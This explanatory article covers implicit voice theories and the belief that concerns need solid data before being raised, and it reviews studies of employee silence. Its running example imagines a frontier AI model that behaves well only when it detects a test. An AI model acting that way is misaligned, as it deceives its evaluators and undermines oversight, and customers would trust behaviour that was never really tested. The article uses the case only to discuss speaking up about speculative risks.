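# Implicit voice theories and the demand for evidence before raising speculative AI risks

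## What do "voice", "silence" and "speculative risk" mean?

Implicit voice theories are beliefs, held mostly without noticing, about when and why speaking up at work is risky or inappropriate. The organisational researchers James Detert and Amy Edmondson introduced the idea and described five such beliefs. One is that an employee should not raise an issue without solid data or a solution (the data rule). Another is that an employee should not embarrass a superior in front of others (the public-challenge rule). Most research concerns ordinary companies and hospitals. The data rule is a particular problem for people who want to raise a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure, as some people who build advanced AI systems do.

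In an invented but ordinary case, a researcher works at a frontier AI company, one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. For some weeks she has suspected that a new model behaves better when something in its input suggests a test than when it is doing routine work for a customer. She bases this on a handful of odd transcripts and an idea of how training could have produced such a habit, but she has no measurements. At the launch meeting, the head of the project asks whether anyone sees a reason to wait. She expects people to ask first how she knows, so she says nothing, and the launch goes ahead.

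### Voice, silence and having nothing to say

Voice means telling someone with the power to act about a work-related idea, problem or concern. Morrison's review *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014) describes it as informal and discretionary. No job description requires it, and it usually challenges the way things are done. Her follow-up review, *Taking Stock a Decade Later* (2023), excludes talk that stays among peers and whistleblowing to outsiders. If the researcher had shared her worry with a friend over lunch, that would not have counted as voice.

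Silence means knowingly withholding such an idea or concern. Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, quote an older definition by Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos, which adds that the employee withholds the view from people who seem able to change something. The researcher meets this definition because she knew she had a concern and did not raise it when the person who could have delayed the launch asked. An engineer across the table also said nothing, but he had never looked at the transcripts and had nothing to withhold, so he was not silent in this sense.

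The two looked the same to the head of the project. Van Dyne, Ang and Botero (2003), in *Conceptualizing Employee Silence and Employee Voice as Multidimensional Constructs*, proposed that silence is more ambiguous than voice and that observers will therefore misjudge its motives more often. They did not test this prediction in that paper, but it seems plausible.

Researchers have several reasons to doubt that silence is only the absence of voice, which a company could cure by getting people to talk more. One is that people withhold things for different reasons, which can't be identified from the silence alone. *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021) measured four motives among 8,222 people in 33 countries: fear of the consequences, resignation, a wish to protect others, and self-interest, such as keeping a knowledge advantage or avoiding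 extra work.

Voice and silence are also only weakly correlated. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021), in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, pooled 162 papers and found a correlation of −0.15, which means the two behaviours share about 2 percent of their variance. How much someone speaks up therefore predicts almost nothing about how much that person holds back. Lainidi and colleagues caution that the separation may partly come from the questionnaires, or from respondents thinking of different episodes when they answer about voice and about silence.

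Individual cases make the finding less strange. In *I feel I have no voice*, Creese, Byrne and colleagues (2021) surveyed hospital doctors in Ireland. Of the 895 who answered a question about raising concerns over their own working conditions, 227 said they would not. One of them, a junior doctor, saw no point in complaining about conditions but would report a problem with a patient's care immediately, and had done so before. The researcher could likewise speak up more than most of her team about tooling and schedules and still not mention the one worry that was relevant to the launch.

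### Psychological safety

Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can take interpersonal risks, such as admitting doubt, without being punished. Edmondson, who made the concept prominent, describes it in HR Magazine's *The importance of psychological safety* as a climate in which people expect one another to speak up. It differs from self-confidence because it concerns how colleagues will react, so a self-confident person can work in an unsafe team.

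Morrison writes that the field had come to see the choice to speak as depending on two judgements, whether speaking will change anything and whether it will harm the speaker. Sherf and her co-authors found that the first, which they call perceived impact, is more closely related to voice, and psychological safety to silence. If so, convincing the researcher that the company acts on good ideas might lead her to offer more of them without making her more willing to say what she is afraid to say. Morrison adds that people often stay silent without weighing anything, because fear and long-held beliefs about hierarchy can keep them quiet before they have thought about it.

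Researchers distinguish promotive voice, which offers suggestions, from prohibitive voice, which warns of problems. Morrison noted in a 2014 review that safety is more closely tied to prohibitive voice. In her 2023 review, she reported that prohibitive voice makes speakers more anxious, while promotive voice makes them prouder.

Edmondson recounts in HR Magazine that Enno Siemsen and his colleagues studied several American manufacturing and service companies and found that a psychologically safe workplace helps people speak up even when they lack confidence in what they know. She adds that confidence is an unreliable guide to the quality of an idea. A team that hears only from people who feel certain will miss some good warnings, as well as a fair number of bad ones.

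### What people keep to themselves

The idea that whole organisations can fall silent comes from Morrison and Milliken's (2000) *Organizational silence*, a theoretical paper that models how silence arises but does not measure how common it is. Their shorter account, *Sounds of Silence*, traces the problem to managers who fear negative feedback and tend to believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that agreement is a sign of health. Such managers seldom ask for opinions and react badly to the ones they get. Employees then talk to one another and conclude, often on thin evidence, that speaking up is dangerous or useless. If a colleague voices dissent and soon afterwards misses a promotion, rumour links the two, whether or not they were related. Top managers may mistake the silence for consensus.

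The early source on what individuals withhold is *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003). The researchers interviewed 40 full-time employees, recruited from part-time MBA classes at an American university, for 25 to 45 minutes each. They asked about times when the person had felt unable to raise something with a superior, and why. Thirty-four of the 40 (85 percent) had felt unable, at least once, to raise an issue they thought important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up.

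The most common subject was the competence or performance of a colleague or boss, which 37.5 percent mentioned. Next were problems with how the organisation worked and ideas for improving it (35 percent), pay (27.5 percent), disagreement with company policy (22.5 percent) and ethical or fairness issues (20 percent). The example in the paper closest to the launch meeting came from a man at a non-profit, who said that he and his colleagues generally did not tell project directors about holes in the research process.

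As for why people stayed silent, 30 percent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5 percent feared damaging a relationship, 25 percent thought speaking would make no difference, 22.5 percent feared retaliation, and 20 percent did not want to hurt or embarrass someone else. Their own inexperience or junior rank was mentioned by 32.5 percent, and a hierarchical or unsupportive organisation by 30 percent. The paper's explanation centres on the label. Someone seen as a troublemaker loses credibility, drops out of useful conversations, struggles to get cooperation, and eventually does the job worse, which seems to confirm the label. The paper calls this part of its account speculative.

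Apathy can be a more common reason for silence than fear. Of the 200 Irish doctors who explained their silence about working conditions, Creese and colleagues classed 140 as apathetic, because the doctors expected no change, and 78 as fearful. Eighteen doctors gave both kinds of reason.

None of the categories that Milliken and colleagues used for the reasons is a lack of proof, but the data rule may still play a part in silence. The interviewers asked people what they thought would have happened if they had spoken, so people were likely to answer with consequences. Many of the issues also needed no proof because the respondents had seen them first hand, such as a colleague going to the opera for three hours during a working day. And people may not think to mention a rule they take for granted. The study is too small to settle much, and its respondents were relatively young business students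 recalling past events, though Milliken and colleagues suspect that such students would, if anything, understate their silence.

The study suggests that the researcher may not have been alone. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet about an issue, 26 gave some reason to think that their colleagues were also uneasy about raising it.

### Speculative risk

She could not have proved her worry, which sets it apart from most of those in the interviews. A speculative risk is a possible harm that has a stated mechanism but has not occurred and cannot yet be tested directly.

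The mechanism matters because other people can dispute it. She can explain how training might have rewarded the model for behaving well whenever it detected signs of a test. A general feeling that the model is untrustworthy would not count as a speculative risk. No customer has been harmed; if one had, she would be reporting an incident. Her concern is hard to check because the obvious method is another test, which the model may recognise.

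Many concerns lack data without being speculative in this sense. Suppose she had suspected that a logging script was dropping one record in fifty. She would have had no figures for that either, but she could have produced them in an afternoon, so a manager who told her to come back with numbers would have delayed the conversation only that long. The same reply about the model might postpone the conversation until someone invents a better instrument, which could take a month or several years. A concern therefore stops being speculative once somebody finds a way to check it.

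Calling a risk speculative implies neither that it is unlikely nor that it deserves belief. An inventive person can easily think of many ways AI could cause harm, and most of them will be wrong. People who want evidence before they listen are responding to a real problem, because attention is limited and a plausible story takes far less effort to produce than to refute.

### Three different bars

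An evidentiary bar is the amount and kind of evidence people expect a concern to have before someone raises it, listens to it or acts on it. These are at least three different thresholds, and arguments about how much evidence is enough often go wrong because the two sides have different ones in mind.

The bar for mentioning a concern determines whether the researcher may say in the meeting that a few transcripts bother her, and why. If she is wrong, the company loses a few minutes and she perhaps loses a little standing. The bar for investigation determines whether two colleagues should spend a week on the question. That costs money and takes them away from other work, so it is fair to ask why this concern deserves the week more than the others in the queue, and what result would change anyone's mind. The bar for stopping the project determines whether the launch should wait. A mistake there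 may have serious consequences, and much depends on whether she must show that the model is dangerous or the project's head must show that it is safe.

It is consistent to set the first of these very low and the last very high. A manager can welcome half-formed worries and still demand strong evidence before cancelling a launch. Edmondson makes a related point when she treats psychological safety and performance standards as separate dimensions, so a team can be high on both.

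In practice, people can confuse the standard of evidence for raising a concern with the standard for stopping a project, and a launch meeting makes this especially likely. The only decision there is whether to go ahead, so anything the researcher says will sound like a vote to stop. She knows this, so she holds her remark to the standard for stopping. The head of the project may do the same. Morrison and Milliken observe that managers who hear concerns about a planned change may attribute them to self-interest or misunderstanding, when the employee really thinks the change would be bad for the organisation.

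If a company must investigate every concern that anyone mentions, perhaps because the minutes record it and a lawyer may one day read them, it would be reasonable to expect more than a hunch before someone raises one. The case for requiring little evidence when a concern is first raised therefore depends on whether people can hear one, and sometimes set it aside, without treating it as a demand for investigation.

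For everyday suggestions, the data rule does little harm and probably some good. Someone who wants to change a workflow can usually try the change on a small scale and bring back the results, which improves the suggestion. The researcher can't run a small trial. If she follows the same rule, her worry does not meet even the lowest bar, and the people who might have found a way to test it never hear about it. Does a rule that suits everyday suggestions work badly for risks that cannot yet be shown?

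## What are implicit voice theories, and how were they found?

The data rule comes from research on ordinary workplaces. James Detert, then at Cornell University, and Amy Edmondson of Harvard wanted to know why some employees at a company kept quiet although they had opportunities to speak. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reports four studies of the taken-for-granted beliefs that they thought were responsible. They concluded that many people hold such beliefs, and that these help to explain silence that personality, job attitudes and working conditions don't account for.

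### Four studies

Knoll, Neves and colleagues describe the puzzle behind the research in *A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate*. Most scholars had explained silence by the two deliberate judgements that Morrison describes, about whether speaking up would have any effect and whether it would be risky. On that view, employees should speak up more when a company gives them more occasions to do so. Yet some employees who had such occasions still reported that speaking was pointless or that they were too afraid. Detert and Edmondson saw cases like this in a company they were working with, and looked for an explanation in people's beliefs about authority in general.

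In the first study they interviewed employees of one corporation, which Edmondson describes in HR Magazine as large, multinational and high-tech. She says they interviewed more than 230 people from all levels, regions and functions. Larsen gives the number as 190 in her summary of the research for managers, *In the Presence of Power*. The two figures may come from different counts of the same interviews, and both are several times the 40 people Milliken and her colleagues interviewed.

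The interviews covered specific occasions when people had or had not spoken up to their manager or someone higher. Agility Visual's *Speaking upward is referred to as “voice”* quotes the paper's definition, under which the person had to believe they could raise something important, face to face, with someone who held power through their position. Detert and Edmondson called these moments "latent voice episodes", according to Adam Smith, Esq., a blog about law firms.

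Edmondson writes that the interviewees held back ideas for improvement as well as bad news and dissent. The withheld ideas surprised her most, and they most need explaining. It is easy to see why an employee might not tell a manager that a project is failing. But a useful suggestion could please the manager, so an employee who withholds one presumably expects it to cause trouble.

The two researchers used thousands of pages of transcripts to work out five beliefs that seemed to lie behind the decisions. These beliefs are their interpretation of other people's stories, and someone else might have divided them differently. For example, two of the five concern making the boss look bad in front of other people, and Agility Visual illustrates one of these with a statement that its own table lists under the other.

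Employees of a single company may also share habits that their employer taught them. In the second study, Detert and Edmondson used a survey to find out whether the beliefs from the interviews were more general. A survey can show that people recognise and endorse a belief when they read it, but not that the belief governs what they do in a meeting.

In the third and fourth studies, Detert and Edmondson built a questionnaire of 20 statements, four for each belief, and checked it in two ways. They first tested its discriminant validity, or whether it measures something distinct from related concepts. If a score for "speaking up harms careers" only showed that someone is timid or dislikes the boss, the new concept would be unnecessary.

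The second check was for incremental predictive validity, which is whether the beliefs help predict silence beyond the factors researchers already know about, here personality traits, attitudes and features of the workplace. The usual method is to calculate the share of the variation in silence that the known factors account for, *R*²₁, then add the new measure and calculate the share again, *R*²₂. The gain, Δ*R*² = *R*²₂ − *R*²₁, would be close to zero if the beliefs merely reflected timidity or having a bad boss. Detert and Edmondson found that the beliefs significantly improved the explanation of silence. "Significantly" here means that the gain, which could be large or small, is unlikely to be due to chance.

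This result doesn't isolate the effect of the data rule, because Detert and Edmondson combined the five beliefs into a single score. They did so on the ground that all five rest on the same self-protective assumption, that speaking up to authority is risky or will seem inappropriate. Knoll and colleagues point out that the original paper focused on how well the beliefs predict silence as a group rather than individually. They add that it reported reliability only for the whole questionnaire and gave no data on its factor structure, meaning whether the statements actually fall into five groups. The result therefore supports the claim that people who hold more of these beliefs, or hold them more strongly, are more often silent, but it does not establish that the demand for data alone keeps anyone quiet.

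The effect may also run in the other direction, because people who have kept quiet for years for some other reason may come to endorse beliefs that make their silence look sensible. Later tests of the scale have had mixed results.

### The five theories

All five beliefs are predictions about how people with power will react. The table lists each belief with a questionnaire statement from the lists in Knoll and colleagues and Agility Visual. Long statements are shortened.

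| Theory | What the believer expects | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| The presumed target takes offence | Whoever set up or runs the present arrangement identifies with it and will hear a suggestion as criticism | Someone who helped create a routine "is likely to be offended when others suggest changes" |
| Solid data or solutions are needed (the data rule) | A speaker without evidence, answers or a fix will look bad | "Presenting underdeveloped, under-researched ideas to your group is never a good idea" |
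| Do not bypass the boss | Exposing the boss in front of his or her own superiors will look disloyal | Nobody should ask a question in front of the boss's boss if the boss may be unable to answer it |
| Do not embarrass the boss in public (the public-challenge rule) | Bosses want to hear difficult things in private first, with time to prepare | People should "always pass your ideas by the boss in private first" |
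| Speaking up harms careers | Managers punish people who challenge the way things are | "Pointing out problems, errors, or inefficiencies might very well result in lowered job evaluations" |

The third and fourth rules differ in who is listening. The rule against challenging the boss publicly applies in front of any group, including the boss's own team. The rule against bypassing the boss applies only when someone senior to the boss is present. Speaking up then counts as disloyal because it may make the boss's superiors think less of the boss.

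The first theory is about what employees presume, not a claim that managers are vain. A manager may privately hate a reporting system she inherited, and her staff may still avoid criticising it because they assume it is hers. A mistaken belief can keep someone quiet just as well as a correct one, so whether managers actually punish or resent people who speak up is a separate question.

The fifth theory overlaps with the fear that Milliken's interviewees described, but it is more general than "my manager is vindictive". One statement on the questionnaire is about what brings rewards "in organizational life", which covers any employer. Someone can therefore hold the theory on the first day of a new job, before the new boss has done anything.

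### From belief to silence

Knoll and colleagues describe an implicit theory as two pieces of stored knowledge joined in an if-then form. The "if" is a picture of a kind of person or role, such as someone in authority. The "then" is a script for how to behave around that kind of person. The public-challenge rule, for example, might be "if the boss has an audience, then save the difficult question for later." The theory is implicit in that its owner no longer tests it, whereas a scientist would keep testing a formal theory.

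Detert and Edmondson proposed that people begin to learn these scripts as children, from parents, teachers and coaches. Larsen gives examples: parents who send children to bed, teachers who want silence until a hand goes up, and coaches who bench a clumsy player. By adulthood, people have a general idea of what happens to those who challenge authority, and they apply it to a new manager. Glassenberg's Harvard doctoral dissertation, *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (2012), likewise describes the beliefs as internalised by employees from dealings with authority over time. If the beliefs start at home, people from different homes should hold different ones. Harutyunyan's *How childhood social class shapes prohibitive voice* set out to test one version of this idea, that people from a higher social class are readier to speak up at work because they grew up with different ideas about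 whether it is safe.

There is little direct evidence for early learning. According to Knoll and colleagues, Detert and Edmondson found that what people remembered of a leader's behaviour had only a small effect on their later beliefs, and that these beliefs did not explain why people with open leaders are less silent. This is what one would expect if people bring their beliefs with them to work. Knoll and colleagues suggest another possible explanation. Such beliefs may stay the same until some event challenges them, so a study that captures no such event will find little change. They think that adults go on learning. For example, a team sees how its manager reacts to a challenging remark, discusses it and draws a conclusion, which the team eventually takes for granted.

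Implicit voice theories may rest on an evolved fear of high-status people. Agility Visual recounts a 2009 argument by Jennifer Kish-Gephart, Detert, Edmondson and Linda Treviño that humans evolved to learn this fear quickly and lose it slowly, as with fears of snakes and heights, because our ancestors could be exiled or killed for challenging a powerful member of the group. On this account, nearly everyone has the fear, but their particular beliefs about speaking up vary with experience. This is a hypothesis about the remote past, and the case for the five theories does not depend on it.

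At work, a cue such as a senior person or a full room then sets off the script. Knoll and colleagues borrow an explanation from neural network models of memory, in which each encounter with a pattern strengthens the links that make it up, until even situations that only resemble the original activate it. An employee may therefore be as cautious with an approachable manager as they once learned to be with a headmaster. Much of the time this does no harm, and it saves people from working out how to behave each time the boss walks in, which most would rather not do. It becomes a problem when a new situation needs fresh thought.

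Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson as writing that an employee's reluctance at this point is sometimes less a sharp fear than a feeling that speaking up would be "wrong or out of place". An earlier account of the research put more emphasis on fear. In an interview from Harvard Business School's *Working Knowledge*, quoted by Adam Smith, Esq., the evidence for fear was that people were hurt and frustrated about having kept quiet, so they evidently still cared. Both accounts can be true, since a person may feel only that this is not the moment to speak and later regret staying silent.

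The difference matters when trying to get people to speak up. Someone who knows she is afraid can ask herself whether the fear is reasonable, and a manager can try to reassure her. If she just feels that a remark would be bad manners, she isn't aware of any fear to question or be reassured about.

Psychologists distinguish awareness of a belief from awareness of its effect. If asked, most people could say whether they think it wise to challenge a boss in public, so a questionnaire can measure that belief. Knoll and colleagues argue that employees do not notice when the belief is influencing them. The questionnaire does not measure this influence, so researchers must infer it from the statistical link between the belief and silence. Knoll and colleagues suggest adding other measures, such as response times, which might detect the influence as it happens.

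This doesn't quite fit the definition of silence as knowingly withholding a concern. Larsen even writes that there is no conscious thought or decision, only discomfort. If the discomfort comes so early that the person never quite forms the concern, she has nothing to withhold and is not silent by that definition. More often, she probably knows that she has a concern and is not raising it, but misjudges the reason, which she may think is tact or timing.

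These beliefs tend to last once formed. Agility Visual notes that bad experiences with authority affect people more than good ones, and that people look for confirmation of what they already think. Staying silent also preserves the beliefs, because people who don't speak up don't find out that their boss would have been grateful.

Ju, Ma and colleagues (2019) suggest in *Empowered to Break the Silence* that the five beliefs may be enough to keep people silent because few employees feel a strong inner drive to speak, which implies that someone who cared more might speak anyway. Detert and Edmondson claim in their own summary only that the beliefs add to what other factors explain, so *'Be a Model, Not a Critic'* probably overstates their finding when it credits them with showing that employees typically rely on these theories, rather than on formal systems, in deciding whether to speak.

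### Proof and remedy

Detert and Edmondson call the data rule "need solid data or solutions", which combines two demands. The speaker should have proof, which means having done the research. Another statement on the questionnaire is that, to look good, a person must be able to answer every question that comes up. The speaker should also have a remedy: "Unless you have clear solutions, you shouldn't speak up about problems."

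Both demands have some merit. Requiring proof keeps a group from spending time on a guess that the speaker could have checked alone. People who must propose a remedy can't just leave unsolved problems to a manager, and the person closest to a problem often does know best how to fix it.

The word "or" leaves it unclear whether data or a solution alone would be enough. Larsen takes the strict view that the speaker needs solid data, a solution that completely solves the problem and full answers to any questions. On a lenient view, either data or a solution would be enough, so people could raise most everyday concerns. A support worker who has counted complaints about slow replies could report the count without knowing the cause. A lawyer who finds a clause ambiguous could suggest better wording without evidence that anyone will misread it. The faulty logging script would meet even the strict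 standard, since someone could have both the figure and the repair within a day.

The researcher at the launch meeting has trouble supplying either proof or a remedy. She can't prove her concern yet, because the model may recognise any test she runs. She could propose retraining the model without the feature of training that she suspects, but to show that this had worked, she would need to tell a model that behaves well from one that behaves well only under observation. She has no way to measure that difference, which she would also need to do for the proof.

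Some precautions avoid this problem. The company could release the model to a few customers first, or keep closer records of what it does for them, without settling whether she is right. A sensible manager might accept either as a constructive proposal. But neither is a "clear solution" to the problem she suspects, and a person who has absorbed the data rule may not think either is worth mentioning. A speculative risk will always fail the demand for direct proof, but it may meet the demand for a remedy, depending on whether an easy precaution exists and how literally the speaker takes the rule.

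The statement about under-researched ideas also contains the word "never", so anyone who fully agrees with it will apply it to a half-formed thought about a dangerous product as well as one about booking meeting rooms.

Applying the rule to speculative risks is an inference. The statements that Knoll and colleagues and Agility Visual reprint refer to ideas, suggestions, problems and questions at work, and none mentions a harm that nobody can yet test. The inference seems fair, since people who think they need data to propose a better way of doing something are unlikely to think they need less to suggest that a launch is unsafe. But they might relax the rule when they believe lives are at stake, and the four studies do not settle whether they do.

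### The launch meeting, rule by rule

Any of the five theories could account for the researcher's silence when the head of the project asked for reasons to wait.

She may presume that someone will take offence. The head approved the tests, and a colleague two seats away designed the part of the training that worries her. If she suggests that the model has learned to recognise tests, she implies that the tests missed something and that the training went wrong. She has no particular reason to think either of them is touchy, but she assumes that people are attached to what they have made.

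The data rule applies when she expects to be asked how she knows. She can't give a rate or name a fix, so she would run out of answers by the second or third question.

Suppose a vice-president has joined the call. The head may not know whether anyone has checked for this kind of behaviour, and if the researcher raises it now, the head will have to admit this in front of the person who decides his budget. Under the rule against bypassing the boss, raising it would be disloyal.

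Even with the vice-president gone, the public-challenge rule would apply, because the whole team is listening and she hasn't warned the head in advance. He asked everyone at once, at a point in the agenda where people usually say no, so she may hear the question as a formality. His invitation gives her permission to speak, but the rule requires her to give him time to prepare.

She might also expect to be known as the person who tried to hold up a launch because of a feeling, and expect it to come up at her next review. She could believe this without ever having seen the company treat anyone badly.

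She would not need to hold all five theories to stay quiet. Knoll and colleagues likewise doubt that an employee must score high on every theory in the questionnaire to do so. An observer can't tell which theories kept her quiet, and she may not know herself. If asked at lunch why she hadn't spoken up, she might say that it wasn't the right meeting.

The next morning she could speak to the head alone in his office. The two rules about an audience would no longer apply, because neither a superior nor the team would be there. If only those rules had stopped her, she would now speak. The other three would still apply, though two of them may weaken if he is visibly relaxed about criticism and she trusts him with her career. The data rule would remain, because she would have no more evidence than the day before.

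She may also have to write something down, such as a summary of open issues for the launch file, with nobody watching and an hour to think. Knoll and colleagues expect implicit theories to matter in this situation too, by influencing decisions that people believe they are making on the merits. She might type a sentence about the transcripts, see that it has no number in it, and delete it.

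## How well has the research held up?

In most later studies, people who hold implicit voice theories more strongly also report more silence. The link is weaker when someone other than the employee rates the behaviour, and very little of the evidence concerns the specific belief that employees need solid data before speaking up. Researchers also disagree about whether the beliefs belong to individuals or to teams. There are few studies, and several are doctoral dissertations.

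### Beliefs and reported silence

Glassenberg came closest to repeating Detert and Edmondson's main result. In the third study of his dissertation, he measured the beliefs and the withholding of views in four organisations. The beliefs helped explain withholding even after he controlled for personality and features of the workplace. They also helped explain why people who dislike conflict withhold more, because such people tended to hold the beliefs more strongly.

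Knoll and colleagues analysed survey responses from 696 employees in 129 teams and 67 organisations in Portugal, in industries such as hospitality, finance and health. Respondents read a short description of problems at work, such as a colleague acting inefficiently or immorally. They then rated how far fear and resignation had each kept them silent in such situations over the previous six weeks. All the scales ran from 1 to 7. An employee who scored one point above their teammates on implicit voice theories scored about 0.55 points higher on fearful silence and 0.43 points higher on resigned silence.

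Şahin, Çankir and Serez Arslan (2021) surveyed 494 hospital and school workers in Turkey's Edirne province for *Effect of Implicit Voice Theories on Employee Constructive Voice and Defensive Silence*. They measured only two of the five beliefs, the public-challenge rule and the belief that speaking up harms careers. Adding these two beliefs to their model raised the share of variation it explained in defensive silence (silence out of fear and self-protection) from 24 to 38 percent (Δ*R*² = 0.14).

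Nearly all of that gain came from the belief about careers. Its standardised coefficient was 0.39, compared with 0.08 for the public-challenge rule. A coefficient of 0.39 means that a rise of one standard deviation in the belief went with a rise of 0.39 standard deviations in defensive silence. But the questions about careers and about silence overlap. Someone who keeps quiet and expects speaking up to hurt their career will naturally agree that they avoid expressing ideas "due to self-protection". Part of the 0.39 may therefore come from asking about the same fear twice.

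Experiments have given less support. In Glassenberg's second study, participants responded to a short invented situation, and he varied how dominant a face looked. Participants' implicit voice theories did not predict what they chose to do. After further analysis, he concluded that their answers showed willingness to help someone rather than to speak up, so the result is not evidence for or against the theory.

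Harutyunyan ran a survey, a vignette experiment and two behavioural studies, and found no support for the main prediction about childhood social class. This weakens the idea that people learn the beliefs at home, since class is one of the more obvious differences between homes. It does less to weaken the claim that the beliefs keep people quiet, which could be true even if class does not shape the beliefs. Harutyunyan's exploratory analyses did find effects of a person's current class on voice.

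### When supervisors rate the behaviour

In all the surveys above, the same person answered the questions about beliefs and the questions about silence. This can create a link where none exists. Suppose that a person's true belief is *B* and their true silence is *S*, and that a bad mood *m* on the day of the survey raises both answers by the same amount. The answers are then *B* + *m* and *S* + *m*. If mood is unrelated to either true value, the covariance between the answers (how far they rise and fall together) is

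Cov(*B* + *m*, *S* + *m*) = Cov(*B*, *S*) + Var(*m*).

The last term is positive whenever people's moods differ, so the answers will correlate even if belief and silence are unrelated. A general habit of agreeing with statements would have the same effect.

One way around the problem is to ask someone else about the behaviour. Starbuck (2016) did this in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, with 1,032 employees of an investment firm, 336 of them supervisors. He tested his hypotheses using supervisors' ratings of how much employees spoke up to them, then repeated the tests using employees' ratings of themselves. He also measured creative self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can come up with new ideas, because he expected it to protect people from the effects of the beliefs.

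| Belief | Voice as supervisors rated it | Voice as employees rated it |
|---|---|---|
| Data rule | No significant link by itself, but a negative link that creative confidence made stronger | Predicted voice |
| Public-challenge rule | Predicted voice | No significant link by itself; creative confidence weakened its negative effect |
| The presumed target takes offence | No significant link | Predicted voice, though creative confidence weakened the effect |
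| Do not bypass the boss | No significant link | Predicted voice |
| Speaking up harms careers | No significant link | Predicted voice |

Four beliefs predicted what employees reported about themselves but, taken alone, did not predict what their supervisors reported. The public-challenge rule predicted the supervisors' reports but not the employees' own. If the beliefs strongly affected speech, one would expect at least some of them to predict both.

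Supervisors aren't neutral either, since they may remember the remarks they liked or give credit to the people they like. They also can't see what people withheld, and the theory is mainly about withholding. Voice and silence are only weakly correlated, so a belief could make people withhold more without much change in how often their supervisor hears from them. Starbuck's weak results with supervisors are therefore less damaging than they first appear. This doesn't explain the gap between the columns, though, because employees were also rating their voice and not their silence.

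Şahin and colleagues found another sign that the beliefs may affect voice and silence differently. People who held the public-challenge rule made slightly more constructive suggestions (a standardised coefficient of 0.12), though the researchers had expected them to make fewer. The belief about careers had no effect on suggestions. They point out that employees who hold the public-challenge rule may prefer to talk to their managers privately, which would explain the result, since raising an idea in private is still speaking up.

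The public-challenge rule can still do harm in such a case, because it affects where a person speaks. Colleagues who never hear the idea can't improve it, and a meeting may reach its decision before the private conversation happens. The researcher with doubts about the new model could often visit the project head's office and still say nothing on the day the project head decides about the launch.

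### The data rule by itself

Starbuck's is the only one of these studies with separate results for the data rule. Employees who held it more strongly differed in how much they said they spoke up. Their supervisors' ratings showed no significant difference until he took creative confidence into account. His model for this can be written as

*V* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*D* + *b*₂*C* + *b*₃*DC*,

where *V* is voice, *D* is belief in the data rule and *C* is creative confidence. The effect of the data rule is then *b*₁ + *b*₃*C*, so it depends on how confident the person is. Starbuck had predicted that confidence would soften a negative effect, which would make *b*₃ positive. He found the opposite: the data rule had a stronger negative effect on people who were more confident in their creativity.

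One possible reason is that such people have more ideas, and so hold back more when they believe that an idea needs data. If that is right, the belief would suppress the most ideas among the people most likely to imagine a danger that nobody has seen yet. But this explanation was proposed after the result was known, and the result may be due to chance. Starbuck tested the effects of five beliefs, respect for hierarchy and two kinds of confidence, and also whether each kind of confidence changed the effects of the beliefs and of respect for hierarchy. If he tested each of these separately, he ran about twenty tests. At the usual threshold of 5 percent, an average of one in twenty would come out significant by chance, and two did.

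Other studies combined the five beliefs or left the data rule out. Şahin and colleagues planned to include it. They translated all 20 statements into Turkish and tried them on 30 people, then on another 10 after revising one statement, and found nothing unclear. But respondents to the full questionnaire complained that it was too long and that the statements about the beliefs were hard to answer. Many of the first to reply left those statements blank. The researchers then cut three of the five beliefs, including the data rule.

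Knoll and colleagues kept all five beliefs but shortened the questionnaire to ten statements, two for each belief, and used the total score. This would be reasonable if all five beliefs had a common core, as Detert and Edmondson assumed. Knoll and colleagues tested this by estimating each belief's loading, which is its correlation with that core. Within teams, the belief about careers had a loading of 0.61, the belief about causing offence 0.46, and the rule against bypassing the boss 0.44. The rules about having solid data and about challenging the boss in public had no substantial loading. So knowing that an employee worried about their career more than their teammates did was little help in predicting whether they also thought that ideas need solid data.

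A table in the accepted manuscript swaps the short descriptions of the data rule and the belief about causing offence, but the questionnaire statements are under the right names, so the loadings probably are too.

The combined score appears to reflect mainly the fear of offending or angering someone with power. The data rule may be closer to a standard of good work, the idea that a competent person checks before speaking, and people could hold it without being afraid of anyone. If so, the link between the combined score and silence is poor evidence that the data rule keeps people silent, but it isn't evidence that the rule is harmless either.

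Knoll and colleagues suggest treating the five beliefs as separate contributions to a total, rather than as symptoms of one underlying attitude. On that view, the lack of correlation between them is not a flaw. But a total score then can't show which belief was responsible for a result, so researchers would need to report each one.

Knoll and colleagues' claim that the original paper gave no data on whether the statements fall into five groups seems too strong. Şahin and colleagues quote figures from that paper indicating that a five-group model fitted the answers well, including a comparative fit index of 0.97, where 1 is the maximum. Knoll and colleagues may have meant the loadings of individual statements, which they say elsewhere that the paper omitted. If employees' answers do separate into five beliefs, that is a reason to test each belief separately.

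### What a questionnaire can detect

The theory is about beliefs that people no longer examine, but respondents to the questionnaire have to read a belief and rate it. Suppose an engineer has thought hard about meetings and concluded that under-researched ideas waste everyone's time. She would agree with the statement that presenting such ideas is never wise, and so would a colleague who has never thought about it but feels uneasy without figures. They get the same score, although only the colleague has an implicit theory in the intended sense.

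Knoll and colleagues suggest adding response-time tests, but these would not automatically improve on existing measures. They warn that a new measure must capture beliefs about speaking up, not just good or bad feelings about people in authority. They also reject the common assumption that researchers can only study implicit beliefs with indirect tests, and argue that the right method depends on whether the decision to speak is quick or considered.

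The questionnaire also focuses on fear of bosses, though colleagues can be just as discouraging. Hayley Morrison (2023), in *How Social Hierarchy Steepness Influences Team Voice Behavior*, therefore developed a scale for beliefs about speaking up to people with high status, as distinct from formal power. She tested it in five studies before using it with 68 teams. Her distinction is relevant to the data rule because the person who asks "how do you know?" often has no authority over the speaker. In the launch meeting, it might be a colleague respected for finding mistakes in other people's experiments.

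Another weakness is the lack of longitudinal studies, which would follow the same people to see how their beliefs change. Knoll and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet done one on these beliefs. Their own survey and the Turkish one each captured a single period, so they can't show whether the beliefs or the silence came first. Knoll and colleagues recommend following teams, ideally from the day they form, through events such as a crisis or a change of manager.

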